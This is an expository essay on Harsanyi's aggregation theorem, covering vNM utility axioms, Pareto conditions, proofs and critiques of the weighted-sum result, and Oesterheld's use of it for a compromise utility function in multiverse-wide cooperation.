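# Harsanyi's aggregation theorem and weighted-sum compromise utility functions

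## Preferences over lotteries, Pareto conditions and cooperation without contact

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is a result in social choice theory, the study of how a group can rank its options when its members want different things. The economist John Harsanyi published it in 1955. Roughly, if every member of a group ranks risky options as expected utility theory prescribes, and the group does too while respecting unanimous preferences, then the group ranks options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Most discussion of the theorem concerns its value as an argument for utilitarianism, but Caspar Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, used it to argue that agents across the universe, too far apart to exchange signals, should all maximize the same weighted sum of their utility functions.

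This odd claim draws on theory about preferences over risky options and theory about whether agents who can neither talk to nor affect one another have any reason to cooperate. These two bodies of theory usually have little to do with each other.

### Four axioms and a scale

A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 30 percent chance of a banana and a 70 percent chance of a coconut. In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms if and only if each outcome can be assigned a number such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher probability-weighted average. The number is the outcome's von Neumann-Morgenstern (vNM) utility, and the average is the lottery's expected utility.

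Completeness means that, for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then she finds A at least as good as C. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Someone who would swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay a dollar to swap C for A ends up with A again but a dollar poorer, and the same trades can be repeated.

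Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. This means that any outcome, however terrible, can be worth risking if its probability is small enough. Many people object because they feel they would not accept any risk of death for $10. The standard reply, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), is that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

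Independence is the axiom that people most famously violate. It requires that if an agent finds B at least as good as A, she still does so when both are mixed with the same chance of a third lottery C. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the classic counterexample in the early 1950s. Someone draws one ticket out of a hundred. The safe option pays $2,400 on every ticket; the risky option pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people prefer the safe option. In a second choice, those 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, so the safe option pays $2,400 on 34 tickets and the risky one pays $2,500 on 33. Many people now prefer the risky option. Switching in this way violates independence, because within each choice the 66 tickets pay the same under both options. Decision theorists still disagree about whether this pattern is a mistake. Oesterheld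 adopts the axioms as technically useful and mostly uncontroversial, with a reservation about continuity.

The axioms mention only preferences, but they yield a scale with meaningful distances because those preferences cover lotteries. The encyclopedia's example is a traveller who likes Cardiff best, Amsterdam least and Bangkok in between. We can vary the odds in a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam until she is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. Continuity guarantees that such a point exists. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

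*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) uses fruit to show that the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its prizes. A banana has utility 1 and a coconut has utility 0. A strawberry has utility *s* if the agent finds it equally as good as a lottery that gives a banana with probability *s* and a coconut otherwise. An apple's utility, *a*, is defined in the same way. By independence, the agent finds a coin flip between a strawberry and an apple equally as good as a coin flip between their equivalent banana-coconut lotteries. This compound lottery gives a banana with total probability 0.5*s* + 0.5*a*, so the utility of the original coin flip is the average of the utilities of the strawberry and the apple.

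The endpoints were arbitrary. The traveller could instead put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5. Bangkok would then have to be at 4, and every new number would be four times the old one plus one. In general, if *u* represents an agent's preferences, so does *au* + *b* for any constant *b* and any positive *a*. For example, *u* and 100*u* describe the same agent, because multiplying *u* by 100 multiplies the expected utility of every lottery by 100 and leaves the ranking of lotteries unchanged. The larger numbers don't mean that the agent wants things more.

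The scale of a utility function makes no difference for a single agent, but it can change which outcome maximizes the sum of two agents' utilities. Oesterheld imagines a player who likes strawberry cake four times as much as vanilla. If *s* and *v* are her amounts of each, her utility can be written as 4*s* + *v* or equally as 400*s* + 100*v*. A second player likes both flavours the same, and his utility is the sum of his two amounts. If the first player's function is 4*s* + *v*, total utility is the same whichever of them eats a slice of vanilla. If it is 400*s* + 100*v*, total utility is highest when she eats all the cake of both flavours, although neither player's tastes have changed. The vNM axioms concern how each person ranks lotteries and don't determine an exchange rate between one person's units of utility and another's.

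In this setting, the probabilities are given as part of the lottery, as they are with dice, so everyone agrees on the odds. Cases where people have to judge the probabilities themselves require a richer theory.

### Three versions of unanimity

Suppose that a group has its own ranking of lotteries, alongside its members' rankings. The group's ranking might belong to a committee, or to an imagined planner or "moral observer", as Mongin (1994) puts it in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*. Pareto conditions, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, tie the group's ranking to the members' rankings in cases where the members do not conflict. Pivato sets out the three conditions that matter here in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*.

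Pareto indifference is the weakest of the Pareto conditions. It requires the group to be indifferent between two lotteries if every member is. A case from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk shows that even this has substantive implications. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, neither wants a coconut, and each cares only about their own fruit. In one lottery, a fair coin decides whether both get their favourite or both get coconuts. In another, the coin decides which of them gets their favourite while the other gets a coconut. Each has an even chance of their favourite either way, so both are indifferent between the lotteries. The group must then be indifferent too, even though Ann and Bob are certain to be treated alike in the first lottery and differently in the second. The condition applies *ex ante*, to prospects before the coin lands, and much of the later dispute over Harsanyi's theorem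 is about whether it should.

Semi-strong Pareto also constrains the direction of the group's preferences. If every member finds the first lottery at least as good as the second, then so must the group. A planner who sums Ann's and Bob's utilities and prefers whatever makes the total smallest would satisfy Pareto indifference, because the total does not change between options when both are indifferent. But this planner would violate semi-strong Pareto by giving Ann and Bob coconuts when both would rather have their favourite fruit.

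Strong Pareto adds to the semi-strong condition that if every member weakly prefers the first lottery and at least one strictly prefers it, the group strictly prefers it too. A planner who copies Ann's preferences satisfies the semi-strong condition, because the planner weakly prefers any lottery that Ann and Bob both weakly prefer. But if the only choice is whether Bob gets a strawberry or a coconut, and Bob has a preference while Ann is indifferent, the planner is indifferent too, which violates strong Pareto.

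Each condition implies the weaker ones. Strong Pareto includes semi-strong Pareto by definition. Semi-strong Pareto implies the indifference condition because, if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, everyone finds each at least as good as the other, so applying semi-strong Pareto in both directions makes the group indifferent. Harsanyi used only the indifference condition in his 1955 proof and suggested a stronger one in a footnote. Which condition we assume determines whether weights in the sum can be negative, as the perverse planner's are, or zero, as Bob's is for the planner who copies Ann.

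### The donation game

Nothing so far explains why agents with different goals would adopt a common ranking. A government can impose one, and people who meet can sign a contract, but neither option is available to Oesterheld's agents. The case for cooperation among them starts from a game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter tried out on friends and colleagues for *Scientific American* in 1983. Oesterheld restates the game in simplified form.

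Twenty people receive the same letter. Each must reply with either C (cooperate) or D (defect), without communicating with the others. Sending C gives every other player $2, while sending D gives the sender $5. Each player cares only about her own bank balance, and the game is played once.

Let *k* be the number of other players who send C. A player who sends C receives 2*k* dollars and a player who sends D receives 2*k* + 5, so D pays $5 more whatever *k* is. If all twenty players send D for this reason, each gets $5. If all twenty send C, each gets 19 × $2 = $38. A lone defector gets $43, the highest possible payoff, and a lone cooperator gets nothing.

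The argument for D comes from causal decision theory, on which an agent should judge an act by its effects. One player's postcard has no effect on the other nineteen, so *k* is fixed, though unknown to her, and D adds $5 whatever *k* is. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should instead judge an act by what she should expect on learning that she has performed it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the two theories differ in how they interpret the probability of an outcome on the supposition that the agent chooses a given act.

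Suppose the other nineteen players are exact copies of one player, in identical surroundings. If their reasoning is deterministic, they will send whatever she sends. She can therefore expect $38 if she sends C and $5 if she sends D, so on the evidential view she should send C. The argument changes little if the copies are inexact. One of them may have forgotten a childhood memory or read the letter in a different font, but such differences don't affect how anyone thinks about the game.

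The argument can still hold when the correlation is far from perfect. On the evidential view, sending C is worth $2 times the number of other cooperators one expects given that one sends C, and sending D is worth $5 plus $2 times the number one expects given that one sends D. C is therefore better when the first number exceeds the second by more than 2.5. With nineteen other players, each must be about 13 percentage points more likely to cooperate if one cooperates oneself.

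Hofstadter called this kind of cooperation superrationality. He based his argument more on shared rationality than on physical likeness. He wrote that schoolchildren do not choose the answer to 507 divided by 13; they work it out, and those who do so correctly get the same answer. Likewise, if there is a rational answer to the letter, rational players will all find it. Oesterheld prefers to argue from similar decision procedures, since outside a thought experiment there is no authority to certify that everyone is rational.

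Hofstadter's argument did not persuade most of his own players, and the early replies strongly favoured D. In a later postscript, Hofstadter (1985) reported that clear-headed friends had followed the argument, granted it some odd kind of validity and rejected it anyway. The logician Raymond Smullyan insisted on defecting even against his own clone. Hofstadter even wondered whether the one-shot dilemma might be undecidable within existing logic. Playing the game will not settle the dispute. When a player cooperates with her copies and collects $38, a causal decision theorist will point out that the copies would have cooperated anyway, and that she could have had $43. Oesterheld's proposal assumes evidential decision theory, or one of several newer theories that agree with it here. This assumption also limits who the partners can be. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) observes that it would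 be foolish to cooperate with a causal decision theorist, who will not cooperate in return.

The argument for cooperating also weakens when a player already has good evidence about what the others will do, which is why it is applied to agents beyond Earth. Suppose a postal worker who has read the other cards, and is nearly always right, tells a player that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. The player's own choice now gives her almost no further evidence about theirs, so she loses that reason to send C, at least unless she committed herself beforehand. People on Earth are usually in something like this position because they know a good deal about one another from other sources, and Oesterheld thinks superrationality has few implications for dealings between them.

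### A universe full of strangers

There are reasonable grounds to think distant civilizations exist. On one popular cosmological model, space is infinite, and eternal inflation and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics also imply a vast number of places beyond anyone's reach. In a large enough universe, some agents will reason about problems like the donation game much as a given human does, though they may want different things. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* argues that goals and ways of reasoning can vary independently, since decision theory is the same for an agent who wants apples as for one who wants money. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts this and thinks it plausible that agents correlate much more with those who share their values. If so, the argument for cooperation loses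 much of its force, because the gains come from agents whose values differ. Otherwise, such agents are in what *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) describes as a collective prisoner's dilemma, with no way to communicate or enforce a deal. Nobody has told them which of their options counts as cooperating, so each has to work out what a cooperator should maximize.

Oesterheld gives the example of an agent who cares only about reducing suffering, in a world where little suffering is left. She can do a bit more for her own cause, worth 1 unit to her, or build a flourishing society worth 100 units to agents elsewhere with other values. Somewhere else, an agent who cares about art and interesting things has nearly run out of ways to make her world more interesting, but could easily relieve the suffering in it. Both do better if both help. The cooperative act seems obvious at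 100 against 1, but less so at 3 against 2. Either comparison assumes a common unit for different agents' utilities, which the vNM axioms do not provide and Oesterheld assumes at this stage. To cooperate in less lopsided cases, the two agents need a rule for trading off their values, and they have to arrive at the same rule without discussing it.

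## Harsanyi's aggregation theorem: statement, proof and limits

Harsanyi's theorem rules out most of the ways in which a group could trade off its members' values. Suppose a group has *n* members whose preferences over lotteries satisfy the vNM axioms, so that member *i* has a vNM utility function *u*ᵢ. The group has preferences over the same lotteries. These satisfy the axioms too, and *U* is a vNM utility function for them. If the group's preferences also satisfy Pareto indifference, there are numbers *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ and *b* such that, for every outcome,

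*U* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ + *b*.

The numbers *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the weights, and the constant *b* does not affect any choice. The converse also holds, because if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, each term of the sum is the same for both, so a group that maximizes the sum is also indifferent.

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, presented the theorem with Pareto indifference alone, which allows weights of any sign. Stronger Pareto conditions give tighter conclusions, which Pivato takes from a 1991 survey by the economist John Weymark. We can always choose weights that are zero or positive under semi-strong Pareto, and all positive under strong Pareto. For given utility functions, the weights are unique if the members have "independent prospects", meaning that for each member there is a pair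 of lotteries between which she has a preference and everyone else is indifferent.

### Two people and four outcomes

Ann and Bob from the last section show where the sum comes from. Each cares only about their own fruit. In outcome A, Ann gets her apple and Bob gets a coconut. In B, Bob gets his strawberry and Ann gets a coconut. In C, both get coconuts. In D, both get pears. Each finds a pear as good as a 60 percent chance of their favourite fruit and a 40 percent chance of a coconut.

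| Outcome | Ann's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Suppose a fair coin decides between D and C. Ann's expected utility is 0.3, and so is Bob's. A second lottery gives A with probability 0.3, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.4. Ann now has a 30 percent chance of her apple, so her expected utility is again 0.3, and the same goes for Bob. Both are indifferent between the two lotteries, so by Pareto indifference the group is too. Since *U* is a vNM utility function, this means that

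0.5*U*(D) + 0.5*U*(C) = 0.3*U*(A) + 0.3*U*(B) + 0.4*U*(C).

The zero of the group's scale is arbitrary, so let *U*(C) = 0. Then *U*(D) = 0.6*U*(A) + 0.6*U*(B), which is a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities for D, with *U*(A) and *U*(B) as the weights. The group can choose how much to value A and B, but those choices determine how much it values D.

A planner might think it is good in itself when Ann and Bob do equally well. She sets *U*(A) and *U*(B) to 1, which commits her to 1.2 for D, but she adds a bonus of 0.2 because D treats them equally, making *U*(D) 1.4. She therefore values the coin flip between D and C at 0.7 and the second lottery at 0.6, although neither Ann nor Bob has a preference. If we raise the probabilities of A and B to 0.32 each, Ann and Bob both prefer the second lottery, but the planner values it at only 0.64 and still picks the coin flip. Giving C the same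 bonus, since Ann and Bob are equally well off there too, widens the original gap, because it adds 0.1 to the coin flip and only 0.08 to the original second lottery.

If Ann and Bob cared about equality themselves, their own utilities for D would already reflect it, so the planner's bonus is a further concern that neither of them has. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about what goals to give an AI, argues that people want to add such a term because of their intuitions about distributing goods, which are a poor guide to distributing utility. This argument has some merit, because someone with nine apples may get little from a tenth, so even a plain sum of utilities often favours spreading apples around. Critics who still want the group to care about fairness have to reject one of the theorem's premises, as the economist Peter Diamond did in 1967.

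### A proof for any finite number of outcomes

The example used one well-chosen pair of lotteries. In *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, Hänni (2023) shows how to find such a pair whenever *U* is not a weighted sum. The proof is short and was inspired by one of the economist Peter Hammond's.

With *m* possible outcomes, a utility function is a vector of *m* numbers, and a lottery is a vector of *m* probabilities that add up to 1. The expected utility of a lottery is the dot product of the two vectors, which we get by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. Let *e* be the vector whose entries are all 1. We want to show that *U* lies in the span of *e*, *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ, meaning that we can make *U* by multiplying these vectors by numbers and adding the results.

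Like any vector, *U* is the sum of a part *s* that lies in the span and a remainder *w* that is perpendicular to it, meaning that the dot product of *w* with every vector in the span is zero. In particular, *w*·*e* = 0, so the entries of *w* add up to zero. We can therefore read *w* as a shift of probability from some outcomes to others. If we add a positive multiple of *w* to the lottery in which all outcomes are equally likely, the result is another lottery, as long as the multiple is small enough that no probability becomes negative.

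Because *w*·*u*ᵢ = 0 for each member, the shift leaves everyone's expected utility unchanged. All members are therefore indifferent between the two lotteries, so by Pareto indifference the group is too, and *U*·*w* = 0. Since *U* = *s* + *w* and *s*·*w* = 0, *U*·*w* also equals *w*·*w*, the squared length of *w*. So *w* is zero, and *U* is a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant.

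In the example, with the outcomes in alphabetical order, Ann's vector is (1, 0, 0, 0.6) and Bob's is (0, 1, 0, 0.6). Together with *e*, they span three of the four dimensions. The direction orthogonal to all three is (−0.3, −0.3, 0.1, 0.5), which is the difference between the coin flip and the second lottery. Ann and Bob are both indifferent to a shift of probability only if it is a multiple of this vector. The egalitarian planner's vector is (1, 1, 0, 1.4), and its dot product with this direction is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1.

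We use a separating hyperplane to get non-negative weights from semi-strong Pareto. Let *C* be the set of all linear combinations of *e*, *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ in which every *u*ᵢ has a non-negative coefficient and *e* has a coefficient of either sign. This set is a closed convex cone. If *U* were outside *C*, some vector *v* would have a negative dot product with *U* and a non-negative dot product with everything in *C*. Both *e* and −*e* are in *C*, so *v*·*e* = 0 and *v* is again a shift of probability. No member would object to this shift, since *v*·*u*ᵢ is never negative, but it would lower the group's expected utility. This would violate semi-strong Pareto, so *U* is in *C*.

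To show that the weights can all be positive, suppose that every set of non-negative weights that yields *U* gives Ann zero. The duality theorem of linear programming then guarantees a shift of probability that Ann strictly prefers, that no one opposes and to which the group is indifferent. Strong Pareto rules this out, so some set that yields *U* gives Ann a positive weight. The same is true of every other member. Averaging one such set for each member gives a set that still yields *U* and in which every weight is positive.

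Harsanyi's own proof had a gap because, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, he assumed without saying so that we can freely recombine what happens to different people, so that any outcome for Ann can occur alongside any outcome for Bob. Michael Resnik noticed this in 1983, and Harsanyi made the assumption explicit only in 1992. d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, identify the assumption as independent prospects and credit Zoltan Domotor and Kim Border with showing that the theorem does not need it. Fishburn published another proof without it in *On Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1984), and Hammond published a simpler one in 1992. The proof above doesn't need the assumption either, but without it more than one set of weights will fit.

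### What the theorem leaves undetermined

Suppose that A and B are impossible, so that Ann and Bob will get either two pears or two coconuts. A group that values D at 1.2 and C at 0 then has a utility function with weights 1 and 1, since 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. But the weights 2 and 0 fit equally well, and so do 3 and −1. All these weights describe the same preferences, so the group respects strong Pareto whichever we use. Strong Pareto therefore guarantees only that we *can* choose positive weights.

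The weights can fail to be unique even when members don't agree about everything. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, consider a third person whose utility is 2*u*₁ + 2*u*₂. If the group's utility is also 2*u*₁ + 2*u*₂, the three people's weights could be 1, 1 and 0.5, or 4, 4 and −1, or −1, −1 and 1.5. With *m* outcomes, at most *m* − 1 people can have independent prospects, so the weights are never unique in a group of *m* or more.

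This is harmless for a group that only wants to know what to do, since every set of weights gives the same ranking. A more serious problem is that the theorem doesn't determine the ranking. Let all four outcomes be possible again, with a weight of 1 for Ann and a weight of *k* for Bob. Then A is worth 1, B is worth *k*, and D is worth 0.6 + 0.6*k*. A is best if *k* is below 2/3, D is best if *k* is between 2/3 and 3/2, and B is best if *k* is above 3/2. A group can satisfy every premise of the theorem with any positive *k*. Two agents who both accept Harsanyi's conclusion but use different values of *k* can therefore work towards different outcomes, which agents who cannot communicate need to avoid.

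We also can't tell from the weights alone how much each person counts. If we multiply Ann's utility function by 100, we have to divide her weight by 100 to describe the same group preferences. Equal weights therefore have no special significance until someone has chosen a scale for each person's utility function.

d'Aspremont and Mongin show what it takes to get equal weights. They treat the group's ranking as the output of a function whose input is a list of vNM utility functions. The members' preferences stay fixed, but the numbers that represent them can vary. They then impose a neutrality condition, under which the group's ranking of two options depends only on the utility levels that the members get from them. If the range of possible utilities is rich enough, the same weights apply to every list. If it also makes no difference which member has which utility level, and the group prefers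 any change that benefits someone and harms nobody, the group ranks options by the plain sum.

The mathematics is sound, but a plain sum depends on the scales used for each person's utility, as it did with the two cake eaters. The sum means nothing until someone chooses a scale for Ann and a scale for Bob, and choosing them already involves comparing the two people. Harsanyi argued for equal weights separately, with his impartial observer theorem, which is about what someone would choose if she had an equal chance of being anyone.

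Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that John Broome thought the aggregation theorem presupposes interpersonal comparisons of utility, while Richard Jeffrey thought they follow from it. They side with Jacob Nebel, who argued in 2022 that neither is true. On their account, Ann's weight is the amount by which the group's utility rises when Ann's rises by one unit on her own scale. It does not imply that a unit of Ann's utility is larger or smaller than a unit of Bob's. Harsanyi compared the group to a rational agent deciding under uncertainty, who must act as if she assigned probabilities to hypotheses even when she has no objective basis for them. In the same way, a group that satisfies his premises must act as if it could compare its members' utilities.

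### Utility, welfare and bargains

Harsanyi thought he had found a new foundation for utilitarianism. The economist Amartya Sen objected that the theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such – only linearity". Utilitarians want to add up welfare, meaning how well people's lives go. But a vNM utility function describes which lotteries a person prefers, and the axioms don't guarantee that it measures her welfare.

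The difference matters when people are cautious. Suppose that each person's vNM utility is the square root of her welfare. If two people each have a welfare of 5, their utilities add up to about 4.47. If one has 10 and the other has 0, the total is about 3.16. A utilitarian is indifferent between the two situations because total welfare is 10 in both, but a group that adds up vNM utilities prefers the equal one. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that such a group follows prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off.

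Weymark made the related argument that we should attach no ethical significance to the formula's linearity, because it results from using the vNM representation, which is merely convenient. Any increasing transformation of Ann's utility ranks lotteries in the same order as the original, provided we apply it to the expected utility of the whole lottery. Suppose we describe Ann and Bob by the squares of their expected utilities. A group that maximizes the sum of their expected utilities is then maximizing the sum of the square roots of the new numbers. Its preferences have not changed, but the formula is no longer linear.

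A blog post called *Harsanyi's trick* raises a similar suspicion with an example about holidays. Suppose that the value of a holiday depends only on its remoteness and duration, and that a travel agency sells lotteries over holidays. We define a lottery's remoteness and duration as the averages for the trips it might give us. If the lottery's value is also the average value of those trips, then with suitable units the value of every holiday is its remoteness plus its duration. This is absurd, because we could have measured remoteness by the logarithm of the distance instead, and value cannot be linear in both measures. The mistake was to assume that we value a lottery only for its average remoteness and duration, since we don't have to treat an even chance of a 10,000-kilometre trip or no trip at all like a certain trip of 5,000 kilometres.

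The post concludes that Harsanyi's theorem is a trick of the same kind. This seems right when the numbers measure something other than preferences over lotteries, such as how good an outcome is for someone on an independent scale. It is less convincing for vNM utilities. Ann's utility for a pear is 0.6 because she is indifferent between a pear and a 60 percent chance of an apple. The logarithm of her utility would not reflect this indifference, so the choice of scale is not arbitrary in the way it is for distance.

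Fleurbaey and Mongin respond to Sen's demand for a concept of welfare that does not depend on vNM theory. They imagine a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare, *W*₁ + … + *W*ₙ. They assume that each person's welfare and preferences order these outcomes the same way, but not that welfare is a vNM utility. Their crucial assumption is that the utilitarian can extend her ranking to lotteries while satisfying the vNM axioms and Pareto indifference.

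If she can, Harsanyi's theorem applies to her, and her ranking of sure outcomes must also follow a weighted sum of vNM utilities. Her ranking then has two additive descriptions, one in welfare and one in utility. If one unit of welfare moves from Bob to Ann, total welfare stays the same, so the weighted sum of utilities must too, wherever Ann and Bob started. Given continuity and enough variety in people's welfare levels, Ann's weighted utility must therefore be a linear function of her welfare, rising by the same amount for each extra unit. Anyone else who satisfies Harsanyi's premises must then also rank outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare, though perhaps with unequal weights.

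The proof answers Sen only if a utilitarian can accept the crucial assumption, and in the square-root case she can't. She is indifferent between giving two people welfare levels of 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or 5 and 5. Indifference between the first two requires equal weights on the two people's vNM utilities, but with equal weights the third has a higher sum of vNM utilities. She must give up either the vNM axioms or Pareto indifference for lotteries. Fleurbaey and Mongin accept that these premises are open to serious criticism, and argue only that the theorem is relevant to utilitarianism for those who hold them. They show this, but a critic who thinks people are often cautious about their own welfare has no reason to grant that utilitarians can hold those premises.

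Sen's objection hardly matters for agents who want to strike a bargain. Each wants to advance her own goals, and her vNM utility function describes which risks she would take for them. They don't have to believe that the weighted sum measures how good the world is. Weymark's point is also harmless here, because a non-linear description of the same preferences would lead to the same choices. Hänni lists possible applications, including families, the European Union and alien species that agree to pursue common goals, but warns that it is not obvious how or whether the theorem applies to all of them.

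A bargain raises other difficulties. Harsanyi's moral observer is a single person, and it is reasonable to ask one person for complete and consistent preferences. Several strangers need some other reason to act as if they shared one utility function. The Pareto conditions are easier to justify. Hänni notes that if a joint policy can fail to choose an option that some members prefer and nobody opposes, there is another policy that some members would prefer and nobody would mind. But the parties still need a basis for choosing their weights. A utilitarian can appeal to comparisons of welfare, but a party who expects to lose from those weights has little reason to care that someone else's life would go much better.

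### When the group respects unanimity only roughly

Agents who have to guess one another's preferences will sometimes go against a unanimous preference by mistake. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) shows that if these violations are small, the group's utility function *U* is still close to a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The paper weakens semi-strong Pareto so that when every member finds lottery *x* at least as good as lottery *y*, *U*(*x*) may fall short of *U*(*y*) by at most ε. A group satisfies this condition if and only if some weighted sum with non-negative weights, plus a constant, is within ε/2 of *U* for every lottery. A similar result holds for Pareto indifference and weights of any sign. When the number of outcomes is finite, the distance from *U* to the nearest such sum with non-negative weights is exactly half the largest violation of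 semi-strong Pareto.

We can use this result to measure how far the egalitarian planner is from a weighted sum. Her worst violation involves a coin flip between A and B and a lottery that gives D with probability 5/6 and C otherwise. Ann and Bob each have an expected utility of 0.5 in both lotteries. The planner values the coin flip at 1 and the other lottery at 1.4 × 5/6, or about 1.17, so the violation is 1/6. Some weighted sum must therefore be within 1/12 of her utility function everywhere. The one that achieves this gives Ann and Bob a weight of 7/6 each and subtracts 1/12. Its values are about 1.08 for A and B, −0.08 for C and 1.32 for D, compared with the planner's 1, 0 and 1.4.

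The tolerance is in units of the group's own utility, so whether it is small depends on how far apart the group's best and worst outcomes are. In an example Nascimento takes from Weymark, two people have opposite preferences about the first of three outcomes and are indifferent between the second and the third. If the planner values the third outcome at 1 and the others at 0, the violation is as large as her whole range of utilities, and no weighted sum does better than a constant. If she instead values the second outcome at 0.9, the violation is only 0.1, and some weighted sum is within 0.05 of her utility function.

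The obvious approximate version of strong Pareto is not enough to make every weight positive. Nascimento adds a condition on sequences of alternatives to rule out cases where only a weight of zero gives the required accuracy.

### Members who cannot decide

So far every member could compare any two lotteries. Now suppose Ann knows only that a pear's utility to her is between 0.2 and 0.8. We can describe her by a set of utility functions, one for each value in this range. She finds one lottery at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high on every function in the set. She is therefore undecided between a pear and a coin flip between an apple and a coconut.

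In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) extend the theorem to undecided members and to groups that may be undecided themselves. Under semi-strong Pareto and a technical condition, every utility function in the group's set is a weighted sum of one function from each member's set, with non-negative weights. If Ann and Bob have equal weights of 1 and Bob still values pears at 0.6, the group can value D at anything from 0.8 to 1.4. It can keep the whole range or settle on a single value, such as 1.3, and become more decided than Ann.

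Pareto indifference implies less for undecided members than for decided ones, because undecided members are indifferent between fewer pairs of lotteries and the condition applies less often. As a result, the sum can include two different functions from the same member's set, one with a positive weight and one with a negative weight. Danan and colleagues give an example in which the group's utility is *u*₁ + 2*u*₂ − *u*₂′, where *u*₂ and *u*₂′ both belong to the second member.

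Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, point out that the usual Pareto conditions don't cover a kind of agreement that undecided people can reach. Suppose that Bob prefers policy *q* to policy *p* while Ann cannot compare them. They agree in not finding *p* at least as good as *q*, even though only Bob finds *q* better. Kurata and Nakamura require that if no member finds *p* at least as good as *q*, the group doesn't either. They prove that, whichever function we pick from each member's set, the group's set must then contain some weighted sum of those functions. The proof assumes that there are two outcomes that everyone ranks the same way on all their functions, as Ann and Bob do with D and C.

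Under this condition the group can no longer settle on 1.3 for D, because it has to allow for Ann's lowest valuation of pears as well as her highest. With equal weights throughout, D may be worth as little as 0.8 or as much as 1.4. Since A is worth 1, the group can't say whether A or D is better. If all members have the same set of utility functions up to the choice of scales, a group that satisfies both this condition and semi-strong Pareto must have that set too. The rules that Danan and colleagues describe don't guarantee this, because they allow a group to drop functions that every member considers plausible.

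Danan and colleagues note that a set of utility functions can also represent what an observer knows about someone whose preferences are complete. An agent who has to guess what strangers want is in this observer's position. If she picks one utility function for each stranger, she can always choose between D and A, but another agent may pick different functions and choose the other outcome. If she keeps every combination of possible functions, as Kurata and Nakamura's condition requires, she avoids this arbitrary pick but may be unable to decide between D and A.

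## The shared compromise utility function in multiverse-wide cooperation

Harsanyi's theorem assumes a group that already has preferences, but agents scattered across a universe have no planner or committee whose preferences could count as the group's. Oesterheld therefore treats the group's utility function as one that each agent can adopt on her own, expecting agents who reason like her to adopt the same one. He calls it a compromise utility function, *u*∗.

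### From choosing an act to choosing a function

In a perfectly symmetric situation, nobody needs a compromise function. Oesterheld imagines *n* agents whose decisions are perfectly correlated and who care about unrelated things, so that a benefit to one makes no difference to the others. Each can produce *b* units of utility for herself or *g* units for each of *k* agents picked at random. Because their decisions are correlated, they all make the same choice. If they all help themselves, each gets *b*. If they all help others, each agent has a *k*/*n* chance of being picked by each of the *n* agents, so she can expect *n* × *k*/*n* × *g* = *kg*. She should therefore help others if *kg* is greater than *b*.

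For example, an agent who can produce 5 units for herself or 2 units for each of three others should help the others, because she can expect 6 units in return. The total number of agents doesn't affect this calculation. Neither does the number of uncorrelated agents who accept help and give none, since they behave the same way whatever she does. If she can help only one other agent, she should do so as soon as *g* is slightly larger than *b*, so her own goals get no priority. Oesterheld uses units that are comparable between agents, but the calculation barely relies on this comparability, because each agent compares what she gives up with what she can expect to receive, both measured in her own utility.

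Symmetry also lets an agent know what her choice is evidence for, because the others will do exactly what she does. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* gives a simple case where this is no longer clear. (ECL, or "evidential cooperation in large worlds", is a later name for Oesterheld's idea.) Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send Alice any amount he likes. Each must choose before seeing what the other does. If Alice pays, she has some reason to expect Bob to be generous too. But he might send $1.50 or $4, and either amount leaves both better off than if neither did anything.

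In principle, evidential decision theory still tells Alice to choose the act with the highest expected utility, given that she performs it. For this, she needs a probability for each act Bob might choose, given each act she might choose, while Bob is trying to work out the same probabilities for her acts. Oesterheld thinks this calculation is not feasible, so he replaces it with the choice of a function to maximize, much as game theorists look for Nash equilibria instead of calculating expected utilities directly. Alice and Bob have different acts available, but both can decide to maximize the same function of their two utilities. If Alice's adopting *u*∗ means that Bob adopts it too, she can find the joint plan with the highest expected value of *u*∗ and carry out her part.

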